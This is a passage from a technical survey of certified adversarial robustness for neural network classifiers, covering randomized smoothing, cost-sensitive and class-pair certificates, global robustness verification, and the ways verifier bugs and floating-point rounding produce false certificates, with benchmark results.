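Some recent work avoids most of the sampling. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the vote shares and uses a one-time calibration to turn its predictions into radii with a high-probability guarantee. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also replaces the full calculation with a proxy that takes less computation. Its guarantees are marginal, meaning they limit the error rate over randomly drawn inputs, not the error probability for each particular input.

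### Results on ImageNet

Cohen and colleagues trained networks with several noise levels and chose the best one for each radius. Their certificates used merged rivals.

| Euclidean radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of the smoothed classifier | Best σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 37% | 57% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 19% | 57% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 12% | 44% | 1 |

At radius 1, this 2019 result is still well above the 22.4% that Hu and colleagues' LipNeXt reached in 2026 with a deterministic certificate, though the comparison is rough because the smoothing figure comes from 500 images. Smoothing certifies larger radii, but it needs much more computation per image, and Brau and colleagues describe its guarantee as only probabilistic.

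### What the guarantee covers

With probability at least 1 − α over its random samples, CERTIFY either abstains or returns a class and a radius within which the smoothed classifier g always predicts that class. The base network may still change its prediction after a tiny perturbation. The error probability applies to each image separately, so with α = 0.001, a run on 10,000 images could produce up to ten false certificates on average.

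The certificate applies to the exact vote shares, but classifying an altered image requires estimating them from new samples. Cohen and colleagues provide a second program for this, PREDICT, which compares only the two classes with the most votes and abstains if the difference could be due to chance. It returns a class other than g's with probability at most α. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images when using 100 samples per image, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

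PREDICT may answer where CERTIFY abstains. If 100 votes split 45 to 15 between the top two classes, with the other 40 spread over the remaining classes, PREDICT returns the top class, but CERTIFY can't certify a class whose true share is 45%. Conversely, an attacker can move an image to a point near the edge of its certified radius where the top two shares are almost equal, and PREDICT will then abstain most of the time. The certificate still holds there because g's class hasn't changed.

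Certified accuracy has to count abstentions as failures, because an abstention has no valid radius and leaving it out would overstate the guarantee. *Robust Privacy* (2026), which uses smoothing to protect personal data, reports abstentions explicitly for the same reason. A complete statement of a smoothing result includes the radius, σ, α, the number of samples in each batch and the abstention rule.

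## When should different pairs of classes get different guarantees?

Different pairs of classes should get different guarantees when some confusions do far more harm than others, or when two classes overlap so much that no classifier could keep them ε apart. A class-versus-all certificate at a single ε accounts for neither. *Adaptive Verifiable Training Using Pairwise Class Similarity* (Wang, Eykholt and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes its speed if it reads a limit of 40 as 30, but halts in traffic if it reads a speed limit as a stop sign. Overlap occurs in EuroSAT, a set of satellite images with one label each, where some images show a road crossing a river and either "highway" or "river" would be a fair label. *Relaxing Local Robustness* argues that it may not matter if an attacker can choose between the two.

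### A cost for each confusion

Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, describe the harm with a cost matrix. Its entry $C_{yj}$ is the cost of an attacker changing an image of class y so that the network assigns it to class j, and is zero if that confusion doesn't matter. They certify an image of class y if Wong and Kolter's method gives a lower bound of at least zero on the margin of y over every class j with a positive cost. If all the wrong classes have positive costs, this is a class-versus-all certificate, apart from ties. When the costs differ in size, they add up the costs of the classes that the method can't rule out for each image and report the average over images.

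They also train networks for this property. With $\underline m_j$ as the lower bound on the margin over class j, they add the penalty

$$\log\Bigl(1+\sum_{j\neq y} C_{yj}\,e^{-\underline m_j}\Bigr)$$

to the ordinary training loss. This is the usual worst-case cross-entropy with a weight on each rival, so the pairs with zero cost drop out. The table gives the share of relevant images without a certificate, at ε = 0.2 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10.

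| Confusions that count | Trained for all pairs | Trained for these pairs |
|---|---|---|
| "0" read as "2" | 0.92% | 0.31% |
| "4" read as "9" | 10.08% | 1.02% |
| "8" read as any other digit | 22.28% | 5.75% |
| Any odd digit read as any other digit | 14.45% | 9.97% |
| Frog read as bird | 19.90% | 1.20% |

The gain is generally larger when fewer pairs of classes count. The error on unaltered images hardly changed on MNIST, and it fell from 31.80% to 27.88% in the frog and bird task.

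The rule doesn't require a correct prediction. If the only penalized error is classifying a "4" as a "9", a "4" classified as a "7" still passes, as long as the score for "4" stays above the score for "9" on the whole perturbation set.

### Costs in randomized smoothing

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, apply the same idea to vote shares. In the two-class radius they replace the runner-up with the most popular class that has a cost. If Ω is the set of such classes, the radius is

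$$R_\Omega = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}\bigl(\max_{j\in\Omega} p_j\bigr)\Bigr).$$

No class in Ω can have more votes than the runner-up, so this radius is never smaller than the standard one. Suppose the top class has 60% of the votes, a harmless class has 35%, and a dangerous class has 2%. The standard radius is 0.32σ, but the dangerous class can't win within 1.15σ.

The program estimates the shares from samples, assigning half of the error probability α to the top class and spreading the other half over Ω. It then returns the larger of this radius and the one from merging all rivals. Each radius alone is wrong with probability at most α. For the larger of the two, a simple union bound only limits the error probability to 1.5α, because the merged radius uses all of α on the top class's share.

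On CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean radius of 0.5, the best ordinary training method protected 58.0% of one class's images against being mistaken for one chosen other class. Training that enlarges the relevant radii raised this to 92.4%, with 67.3% accuracy over all classes. Unlike Zhang and Evans, Xin and colleagues give a misclassified image a radius of zero, so the network must have classified at least 92.4% of that class's images correctly. Part of the gain therefore probably comes from the network predicting that class more readily.

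They also tested HAM10k, a set of skin-lesion images, and penalised calling a malignant lesion benign ten times as heavily as the reverse. Their method certified 34.4% of the sensitive images (apparently the malignant ones), compared with 21.1% for the best ordinary method. But it recognised only 41.3% of malignant lesions before any attack, so most of the dangerous errors on this data set occur without one.

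### A larger ε for less similar classes

A cost matrix selects and weights pairs of classes but uses the same ε for all of them. Wang and colleagues vary ε instead. They group classes whose last-layer weights are close together in an ordinary trained network. On CIFAR-10, this puts the four vehicles in one group and the six animals in the other. The true class's margins over classes in the other group must stay positive up to a large ε, while its margins over classes in its own group need a guarantee only up to a small ε, or no guarantee. Training uses a separate specification matrix and loss for each set of margins and adds the two losses.

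Their alternative is a decision tree of networks. The root network classifies an image as an animal or a vehicle, and further networks narrow down the class, each with its own ε. The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255 between the two groups.

| Method | Error on unaltered images | Not certified to stay in the right group |
|---|---|---|
| One network, trained for all pairs | 57.10% | 24.60% |
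| One network, trained for the two groups | 43.66% | 25.32% |
| Tree, every network trained for robustness | 58.75% | 20.28% |
| Tree, only the root trained for robustness | 26.21% | 20.28% |

The ordinary error more than halves in the last row, but nothing prevents an attacker from getting a dog classified as a cat. When Wang and colleagues also trained for ε = 2/255 within the groups, the tree's ordinary error was 36.79%. Even then, they left the final choices between two classes, such as car and truck, without any guarantee.

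The rule for a single network is stricter than necessary for the group guarantee. For a picture of a dog, it requires a proof that "dog" outscores every vehicle class, even on altered copies where "cat" has the highest score, so the answer is still an animal.

A developer has to decide whether ε for a pair of classes should reflect how similar they are or how harmful it is to confuse them. Wang and colleagues assume that confusing similar classes usually does little harm. That may be true of 30 and 40 speed limit signs, but a malignant lesion can look very much like a benign one, and confusing those two is the most harmful error in HAM10k. Similarity would suggest a small ε for that pair, while the potential harm would suggest a large one.

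### Sets of acceptable answers

*Relaxing Local Robustness* lets the classifier answer with a set of classes. A network is top-k robust at an input if the same k classes have the highest scores, in any order, at every point in the perturbation set. A network can be robust in the ordinary sense without being top-k robust. In the four-class example, A has the highest score everywhere between −1 and 1, so the prediction is robust there, but the top two classes change from A and D at x = −0.5 to A and B at x = 0.

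The paper therefore defines relaxed top-K robustness, which requires top-k robustness for at least one k from 1 to K. An ordinary certificate always qualifies because it is the case k = 1. Affinity robustness also requires the top k classes to all belong to a group specified in advance, such as one of the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100.

The proof compares every class in the set with every class outside it. The margin between each pair must exceed ε times the pair's Lipschitz constant, as in GloRo networks. A set of k classes out of N requires k(N − k) comparisons, or 475 for five classes out of 100. The table gives the share of images that have a certified set containing the correct label, at a Euclidean distance of 0.141.

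| Guarantee | EuroSAT | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Single class | 74.9% | 28.1% |
| Affinity groups | 81.9% | 32.3% |
| Relaxed top-K (K = 3 for EuroSAT, 5 for CIFAR-100) | 90.8% | 36.0% |

A guarantee for a set of five classes is much weaker than a guarantee for one class, so these rows aren't directly comparable. However, about 80% of the certified images had a guarantee for a single class. The relaxation mostly helped where the labels overlap. The ordinary GloRo network rejected 39% of EuroSAT's highway images, and the relaxed network certified 72% of those, often with sets such as "highway" and "annual crop".

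### Images with several correct labels

An image can have several correct labels, for example when it shows a person, a dog and a sofa. For such images, *MultiGuard* (Jia, Qu and Gong, 2022) uses a smoothed classifier that returns the k labels the base classifier gives most often to noisy copies of the image. It certifies that at least e of the correct labels stay among those k for every change to the image up to a given Euclidean distance.

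If fewer than e correct labels remain, wrong labels fill at least k − e + 1 places in the answer. The proof rules this out by showing that the correct label in e-th place must keep more votes than the wrong label in place k − e + 1 can get.

Treating the correct labels jointly makes the bound tighter. Suppose the base classifier names one label per copy, and two correct labels have 40% of the votes each. After a move of length σ, either label alone could fall to 10.5%. But their combined 80% can't fall below 43.7%, so at least one of them keeps 21.9% or more. On VOC 2007, a set of photographs with 2.5 labelled objects on average, the method with k = 3 guaranteed 66.4% of the correct labels at distance 0.5, compared with 51.6% for an earlier certificate that handles each label separately.

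### One class to protect

A spammer wants spam to pass as ordinary mail and has no use for the opposite error. Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, therefore certify only the sensitive class of a two-class problem. Their network computes a convex function g of some simple features φ(x) and answers "sensitive" when g is positive. A convex function never falls below its tangent plane, so g can't reach zero within the distance

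$$r(x) = \frac{g(\varphi(x))}{L_\varphi\,\|\nabla g(\varphi(x))\|_*},$$

where $L_\varphi$ is the Lipschitz constant of the features and the star marks the dual norm. For example, let g(x) = x² − 1 with the input itself as the only feature. At x = 3, g is 8 and its slope is 6, so the certified radius is 1.33, while the true distance to the boundary is 2. The argument doesn't work for the other class, because the tangent gives no upper limit on how fast g can rise.

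The certificate needs one forward and one backward pass. In tests, this took 2 to 3 milliseconds per input, compared with 2 to 112 seconds for Gaussian smoothing. On images made from the bytes of malware files, the certified ℓ1 radii were about a hundred times larger than those from smoothing. A radius of r here means that changing any r bytes can't hide the malware from the classifier. Pfrommer and colleagues expect little immediate practical use, since just reordering unrelated instructions can change many bytes.

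When only one class, called "sensitive", is protected, lowering the threshold for predicting it increases every certified radius. But a spam filter with a lower threshold would also stop more ordinary mail. To prevent radii from being inflated this way, Pfrommer and colleagues set the threshold so that both classes have equal accuracy on unaltered inputs. On CIFAR-10's cats and dogs, that accuracy was only 68.0%, compared with 76.1% for a network with orthogonal layers.

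### Ignoring errors made with low confidence

In systems that send doubtful cases to a person, an error matters less if the network is unsure of its answer. *Verifying rich robustness properties for neural networks* (Afzal, Akshay and Gupta, 2025) defines a relaxed robustness that ignores wrong answers whose softmax probability is below a threshold τ. In one example, a network recognised a horse with 85.6% confidence. Changes of up to 16/255 per pixel could make it answer "deer", but no wrong answer reached 80% confidence.

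Verifiers handle linear conditions best, so Afzal and colleagues replace the softmax with a gap between scores. For a threshold of at least 50%, they set

$$\delta = -\ln\Bigl(\frac{100}{\tau} - 1\Bigr)$$

and look for an input at which some wrong class leads every other class by at least δ. For τ = 80, δ is 1.39. If no such input exists, no wrong answer reaches 80% confidence. If the verifier finds one, its confidence may still be well below 80%, because many classes can share the remaining probability. With ten classes, the method guarantees only that it is at least 30.8%. Extra layers at the end of the network encode the condition, so existing verifiers can test it without modification.

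The paper also covers a stricter property, which requires confidence in the original class to stay at or above a set level. One ship image kept its label while the confidence fell from 96% to 22%, so it would pass a test that checks only the label but fail this one.

Confidence is a fragile basis for a guarantee because it can be lowered without changing any prediction. Dividing all of a network's scores by 100, for example, pushes the softmax probabilities toward an even split but leaves every prediction the same. A network that fails the relaxed test could pass it after this change while making the same errors.

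### Guarantees over every possible input

All the certificates so far concern one input at a time. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, instead prove statements about a pair of classes over the whole input space. Any classifier that predicts more than one class has inputs right next to a decision boundary, where a small change can alter the prediction, so their guarantee covers only inputs whose smallest margin, which they call the class confidence, is large enough. For classes c and t, their verifier VHAGaR searches for the lowest δ such that no input classified as c with class confidence of at least δ can be reclassified as t under the permitted changes.

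VHAGaR puts two copies of the network into one mixed-integer program, one for an arbitrary image and one for its altered version. It maximises the first copy's margin for class c on the condition that the second copy classifies the altered image as t. The maximum is the largest margin for c at which an attack can still change the prediction to t. If the solver runs out of time, it still returns lower and upper bounds on this maximum.

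On an MNIST network with 550 neurons, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen studied an attack that blacks out a 5 × 5 square in the middle of the image. The attack cannot make the network classify a "5" as a "4" if the margin is above 2, but ruling out a "0" requires a margin above 13. The largest margin in each class of the data set averaged about 11.6. The guarantee against "0" is therefore valid but may cover few or no real images.

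Once the bound is known, certifying a new image takes only one pass through the network to compute its margin, while a guarantee around one input needs a new proof for every image. But the bound has to hold for every pattern of pixels, including meaningless noise, so it can be much too cautious for real photographs. It is also far harder to compute. For changes of up to 0.05 per pixel on the same network, three hours of computation narrowed the bound only to between 23% and 44% of the largest possible margin. A global Lipschitz constant for the pair gives the same kind of guarantee with much less computation, but its threshold, $\varepsilon L_{ct}$, is only an upper limit on the lowest δ.

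*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) uses softmax confidence to relax the condition, so that two nearby inputs must get the same class only if the network is confident about both. An attacker may still turn a confident answer into a doubtful one, which is acceptable if a person handles doubtful answers. The paper's tool bounds the difference between the two runs of the network directly instead of subtracting separate ranges, which helps for the same reason as forming margins before computing bounds. It verified networks with up to 500 ReLUs, whereas the previous method could handle 15.

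Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, avoid meaningless inputs by sampling from a model of realistic ones. They estimate the share of these inputs for which more than a tolerated fraction of random changes alter the prediction. With high probability, the estimate's error is within a known bound, but an attacker could still search for and find a rare change that alters the prediction.

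### Does choosing the pairs make the guarantee too easy?

A developer who can choose which pairs count can improve the certified results without changing the network, by leaving out the pairs on which it fails. A cost matrix of all zeros would certify every image. For Wang and colleagues' baseline network on CIFAR-10, the share of images without a certificate fell from 69.92% when all pairs counted to 24.60% when confusions within a group were allowed.

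The published experiments also have this problem to some extent. Zhang and Evans chose their single pairs after seeing the baseline's results on the test images, though they made a point of including an easy, a medium and a hard one. They acknowledge that MNIST and CIFAR-10 have "no obvious cost matrices". *Relaxing Local Robustness* chose its EuroSAT groups after examining which images the ordinary network had rejected. These choices are reasonable for demonstrating a method, but the percentages they produce are poor evidence that a particular classifier is safe.

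A uniform ε is also a choice. It treats every confusion as equally serious and every pair of classes as equally far apart, which people rarely believe about an application. Zhang and Evans argue that it also makes training devote much of the network's capacity to unimportant pairs. A uniform ε can be too strict for some pairs and too weak for others, because a value small enough for cats and dogs may be needlessly small for dogs and trucks.

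The reply is right, but a developer still has more freedom with a cost matrix than with a uniform specification. For ten classes, a cost matrix has 90 numbers to adjust, while a uniform specification has one. A good result is weaker evidence when the developer could adjust more numbers after seeing the results.

The remedy is to choose the specification in advance. The pairs, their costs and the ε for each should reflect the harm that each confusion would do, preferably as judged by someone who knows the application and didn't train the network. If the groups come from data, as in Wang and colleagues' clustering, the test images must not be used to form them. The developer also has to set K for a relaxed top-K guarantee, a rule for setting the decision threshold for an asymmetric one, and both τ and the scaling of the scores for a confidence-aware one. The specification should also say how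 to count misclassified images, since Zhang and Evans's rule can pass an image to which Xin and colleagues would give a radius of zero. Reporting the class-versus-all result for the same network as well shows how much of the improvement comes from the easier specification.

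## How can a claimed certificate be wrong?

A claimed certificate can be wrong because its method is unsound, because the program implements the method incorrectly, or because the network in use differs from the one in the proof. Researchers have found false proofs even from α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the annual verification competition in 2025 and 2026.

### Algorithm, program and deployed network

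An algorithm is sound if it never certifies a non-robust input when every calculation is exact. Published methods usually come with a proof of soundness, but some practical shortcuts break it. The false AuditVotes certificates described earlier came from putting shares of the surviving votes into a formula that holds only for shares of all votes. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes SobolBox, a tool that estimates the range of each output from sampled inputs and a search near the extremes. SobolBox reports "robust" if the estimated range contains no violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound" because the estimate can miss the worst input.

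*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* points out a less obvious gap in Lipschitz certificates, including those for Leino and colleagues' GloRo networks. Programs often estimate the layers' spectral norms by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose, then measures how much the matrix stretches the result. The matrix can't stretch any vector by more than its norm, so the estimate approaches the norm from below. Suppose a layer triples one coordinate and doubles the other, so that its norm is 3. Starting from the vector (0.1, 1), one round gives an estimate of 2.06, and a certificate based on that number would give a radius 46% too large. More rounds bring the estimate closer to 3, but it is still below 3 whenever the iteration stops, so the radius is still too large.

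A program that implements a sound algorithm can still issue a wrong certificate, because the code may contain a bug or ignore the rounding errors of computer arithmetic. Even a sound program certifies only the network file and the perturbation set that it receives. If a developer later rounds the weights to 8 bits to save memory, the certificate does not cover the rounded network.

### Why false proofs go unnoticed

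Anyone can check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it, but a false claim of robustness stands until someone finds an input that refutes it. Kaulen and colleagues explain that the organisers of the yearly competition generally don't know the right answers in advance. When tools disagree, the organisers accept a counterexample if it is valid and otherwise believe the tool that reported a proof.

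*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen et al., 2024) describes a case of false certificates from a 2023 verification competition. In one set of problems, which used vision transformers, no participant found a counterexample to any problem, and Marabou, a complete verifier, reported that it had proved them all. Its proofs later turned out to be unsound because of errors in how it used an external solver.

Problems with known answers can show whether a verifier's answer is correct. Any claimed proof of robustness is false if the input has a planted counterexample, and any claimed counterexample is false if the input is robust by construction. A test needs both types of problem, because a verifier that always answered "robust" would be right on every input that is robust by construction.

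### 225 inputs that are robust by construction

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriStress-GT, a framework that generates robust inputs from nine designs. With each design, robustness is easy to prove on paper but can be hard for a verifier to prove.

One design pairs ReLUs with inputs γ + t and γ − t, where γ is a positive constant and t is a weighted sum of the pixel changes. The two inputs sum to 2γ, so at least one is γ or more. The certified class's score is the larger output of each pair, minimised over all pairs, and every rival scores zero, so the margin is at least γ for every image. But a relaxation that treats the ReLUs separately allows both outputs in a pair to be zero. Of 14 inputs tested on this design, PyRAT proved all 14, α,β-CROWN proved 13, NeuralSAT proved 6 and Marabou proved 2.

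Another design gives two ReLUs the same signal s but different constants b > c. ReLU(s + b) is never below ReLU(s + c), so the class's score, which is a positive constant plus an average of such differences, is always positive. The proof again takes one line, but no verifier could prove this for more than 36 of the 46 inputs. A third design sends every permitted input to the same point before passing it to a large ordinary network, so that network's output can't change. The easiest design for the verifiers shrinks the perturbation at each layer, and all five succeeded on all 50 inputs.

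Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on 225 inputs, mostly with a limit of ten minutes each.

| Verifier | Proved robust | False counterexample | Timeout or unknown | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

(The paper's breakdown by design gives nnenum 105 proofs instead of 102.)

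Three verifiers returned a total of eight false counterexamples. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these mainly to numerical tolerances, the small errors a program accepts when comparing numbers. Several verifiers gave false counterexamples when ε was 99.9% of the exact distance to the nearest change of class.

Some of the "known" answers are less certain than others. For 31 inputs, the exact distance comes from a mixed-integer solver, which has its own tolerances. These are also the inputs where ε can lie within a tiny fraction of the limit. For another 22, which use polynomial networks, the researchers searched the perturbation set for a decision boundary from 50 starting points and kept the input if they found none. A failed attack like this doesn't prove that the set contains no boundary. The other 172 labels rest on pen-and-paper arguments.

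To explain the timeouts, the study also measured five properties of each problem, including the looseness of interval bounds and the share of unstable ReLUs. Many unstable ReLUs made little difference when the margin depended on only a few input directions. A timeout leaves a problem without a certificate but never produces a false one.

### A counterexample lost among the rivals

In a separate test with more serious results, Troxell and colleagues set ε slightly above the exact distance, so a counterexample had to exist. A popular verifier, which the paper doesn't name, still certified some of these inputs as robust.

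The error was in a preliminary step that uses mixed-integer programming. The query joined the rival classes with "or". The routine checked them in turn but appeared to return only the status of the last one.

The four-class example shows how a claimed certificate can be wrong. On the interval from −2 to 2, C is the only class that can score higher than A.

| Rival checked | Result for this rival | Status in the faulty routine | Correct status |
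|---|---|---|---|
| B | ruled out | no counterexample | undecided |
| C | wins at x = 2, by 4.5 to 4 | counterexample | counterexample, so stop |
| D | ruled out | no counterexample | counterexample |

The faulty routine ends with "no counterexample" and reports that A is robust. The error is in the step that combines the three pairwise answers, which are all correct. If the routine checked C last, it would return the correct answer, so reordering the classes could hide the bug. With nine rival classes, only one of which can beat A, the routine keeps the counterexample only if it checks that class last.

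Troxell and colleagues give the correct rule for combining the answers:

- Return "counterexample" as soon as any rival has one.
- Return "robust" only after ruling out every rival.
- Return "unknown" if no rival has a counterexample but at least one remains unsettled.

The third line matters as much as the first because a routine that keeps only the last status would also report a proof when one rival is unsettled but a later one is easy to rule out. The verifier's developers accepted a fix that follows this rule.

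### Planted counterexamples

SoundnessBench tests directly for false proofs. Its 26 small networks have 206 planted counterexamples that ordinary attacks don't find. Hiding them matters because most verifiers begin with a quick attack and attempt a proof only if the attack fails.

For each network, Zhou and colleagues generated 20 random inputs with random labels and chose ten near which to plant hidden counterexamples. Near each of these ten, they picked a changed input at random, with every value altered by at least 98% of ε. They then trained the network towards two conflicting goals, which were to misclassify the ten changed inputs by only a small margin and to resist attacks everywhere else. Training on new attacks kept undoing what the network had learned from earlier ones, so they reused the attacks from the last 300 passes. In tests on four settings, training with only the newest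 attack produced no hidden counterexamples.

They then ran much stronger attacks and discarded every planted counterexample the attacks found. On the two networks they examined, the remaining counterexamples lay on average less than 0.001 from the decision boundary, which helps explain why attacks miss them. The table shows how many of the 206 each verifier wrongly claimed to have proved impossible.

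| Verifier | False proofs | Type of network |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on units | 10 | average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 7 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on units | 10 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 4 | average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | tanh and vision transformer |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | |
| PyRAT | 0 | |

The false proofs from α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had the same cause, a bug in auto_LiRPA, the library both verifiers use to compute bounds. An average-pooling layer replaces each block of pixels with its average, and the blocks may overlap. The library treated the step from one block to the next as always equal to the block's width, so it gave wrong bounds without any warning on networks where the two differed. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Because verifiers can share code, agreement between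 two of them is not always independent confirmation. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in its interaction with an external solver, but nobody has established the cause.

A clean result on this benchmark is weaker evidence of soundness than it looks. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou can't handle the vision transformers. They proved nothing on the average-pooling networks, even for inputs without a planted counterexample, so they had little opportunity to issue a wrong certificate there.

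Zhou and colleagues also deliberately broke two verifiers by narrowing both ε and the ranges of the hidden units by the same fraction. On four networks, no false proof appeared until the fraction reached between 26% and 50%. Cutting ε by 3% already excludes the planted counterexamples, so the verifiers presumably needed much narrower ranges before they could prove anything in time. A bug that made every range 10% too narrow could easily pass this test. Because the data have only two classes, each input has a single rival class, so SoundnessBench couldn't have exposed the bug that lost counterexamples when there were several rivals.

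The 2026 competition included a version of SoundnessBench and another set with known answers, called SAT ReLU. The second set encodes 100 random logical formulas as networks, half of them satisfiable. A counterexample exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so the set can reveal both false proofs and false counterexamples. Vibecheck, the runner-up that year, is a verifier that its developers built in two months with an AI coding tool. Ladner and colleagues list no wrong answers for it among 1,947 proofs and 1,161 counterexamples in the main track, but for most of those proofs the only check was that no other tool found a counterexample.

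### Rounding errors

Computers usually store numbers in floating point, which keeps about seven significant digits in the 32-bit format and sixteen in the 64-bit format. From 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 upwards, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are at least 2 apart, and adding 1 to 2²⁴ gives 2²⁴ again.

Suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 1, a hidden unit h = ReLU(x + 2²⁴), and a margin of 0.5 − (h − 2²⁴). In exact arithmetic the margin is 0.5 − x, which falls to −0.5 at x = 1. In 32-bit arithmetic h always rounds to 2²⁴, so the margin is always 0.5, and a verifier that works in 32 bits would certify the network. The certificate is false in exact arithmetic and for a copy of the network that runs in 64 bits, but it is true for a copy that performs the same steps in 32 bits.

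Trained networks seldom have such weights, but an attacker who supplies the network can choose them. Troxell and colleagues cite two papers that use rounding errors to obtain false results from verifiers: Jia and Rinard's *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) and Zombori and colleagues' *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021).

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* describes attacks on Leino and colleagues' program that also use extreme weights. One starts with an MNIST network that has 98.45% accuracy and no robust training. The attacker halves the weights in the second-to-last layer, doubles those in the last layer, and repeats this many times. Because ReLU(z/2) is half of ReLU(z), the changes cancel out and the network behaves essentially as before. But when weights are small, a bug made the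 program compute a Lipschitz constant that was far too small. It counted 98.42% of the test images as both correctly classified and certified at a Euclidean distance of 1.58. The researchers found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 certified images, out of 10,000 in the test set.

Even without that bug, the same attack can work through rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, the square of 10⁻²³ rounds to zero, so a norm computed from squares can come out as zero. A Lipschitz constant of zero means the scores never change, so every positive margin gets an unlimited radius.

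A third flaw was that the program certified any input whose class scores were all equal, at every ε. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input that gives every class a score of zero, and the researchers found such inputs for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 networks. Requiring strictly positive margins would have prevented this.

Rounding also makes it unclear what counts as a counterexample. In the four-class example, A's margin over C is 1.5 − |x|. At ε = 1.49995 the smallest margin is 0.00005, so A is robust. A program that tolerates errors of up to 0.0001 would still accept x = 1.49995 as a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues explain that, under the competition's earlier rules, a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both count as correct.

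Since 2026, the input of a counterexample must lie exactly within the perturbation set. The organisers then run the network on a CPU with one fixed version of the software. If the rival class wins only because of a 0.0001 tolerance, the counterexample can't refute another tool's proof. These rules make the verdicts repeatable, but the reference run also has rounding errors. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that no such rule can settle borderline cases independently of the software.

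### Rounding outwards

A verifier can account for rounding error by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In the example with 2²⁴, the upper end of h's range then becomes 2²⁴ + 2, and the lower bound on the margin becomes −1.5. The true minimum is −0.5, so the bound is loose, but it no longer gives a false certificate.

The looseness is usually far smaller than this, though it builds up over the many additions in a large network. Every step of the program, including any external solver, has to follow the rule. The resulting bounds cover the exact network and a floating-point copy that performs the same operations in the same order, but not necessarily a copy that adds the numbers in a different order, as graphics processors and optimised software often do.

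In Kaulen and colleagues' 2025 report, PyRAT's developers say without qualification that the tool remains sound under floating-point arithmetic. That year it ran on a machine without a GPU. In 2026 it ran on a machine with one, and in their new description the developers limit the claim to calculations on the CPU.

### Proofs that a second program can check

A verifier can also record evidence for a "robust" answer, so nobody has to trust its search. In branch and bound, the record lists the cases and the inequalities that show the margin is positive in each one. A much simpler program then checks that the cases cover the whole perturbation set and that every inequality holds.

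For A's margin over D in the four-class example, the record would contain the two cases found earlier, x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0, and the steps that give their lower bounds of 0.1 and 0.6. The checker doesn't need a record of how the verifier selected the split or which bounds the verifier computed first.

A class-versus-all certificate needs such a record for every rival class, and the checker must confirm that none is missing. This check would have exposed the faulty combination of answers, because a rival that wins somewhere in the set can have no valid record.

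A proof gets larger as the search grows, since a proof with a million cases needs evidence for each one. The checker also needs exact arithmetic or outward rounding, or it could repeat the verifier's mistakes. Zhou and colleagues note that the existing technique works only with particular verifiers. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

A quicker safeguard is to run the network on sampled inputs and check whether each unit's value falls inside the range the verifier computed for it. ACT, another competition entry, does this. A value outside its range reveals a bug, but the verifier may still have bugs even if every sampled value is in range.

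### A certifier with a verified program

Instead of checking each answer, one can prove once that the program can never give a wrong one. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* does this for a Lipschitz certifier written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker.

The program first computes the pairwise Lipschitz bounds described earlier, once per network. For each list of scores, it returns "certified" if the scores pass the GloRo test with these bounds. Dafny checks a proof that whenever the program returns "certified", every input that produces those scores keeps its class within Euclidean distance ε. The proof covers the code itself, so it rules out a wrong formula, a mishandled tie or an omitted rival class.

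To avoid rounding errors, the program stores numbers as exact fractions. It also replaces power iteration with a slower method that always gives an upper bound on a layer's norm. Speed matters less here than in training because the slow stage runs only once. The human effort is a bigger drawback than the running time, since verifying a program takes roughly ten times as much work as writing it. This is one reason to choose a Lipschitz certifier, which is much simpler than a modern branch-and-bound verifier.

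The theorem covers only fully connected ReLU networks described by weight matrices alone, and only the Euclidean norm. It also relies on Dafny and its compiler being correct. Most importantly, it assumes that the scores are exactly those that the weights produce in real arithmetic. It doesn't cover the rounding errors in the scores of a network run in ordinary floating point, and the paper acknowledges that some floating-point problems remain.

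## How should certified results be stated and compared?

A certified result should name the test set and state how many of its inputs have a certificate, how many are known to fail and how many the verifier left undecided. It should also name the perturbation set, the verifier and the time limit, because changing any of these can shift the headline figure as much as a new training method does.

### Certified accuracy and its two bounds

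Certified accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the network classifies correctly and a verifier certifies at a stated ε. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 images and gets these results:

| Outcome | Images |
|---|---|
| Misclassified before any change | 180 |
| Correct, but an attack succeeds | 90 |
| Correct and certified | 610 |
| Correct, verifier returns "unknown" | 120 |

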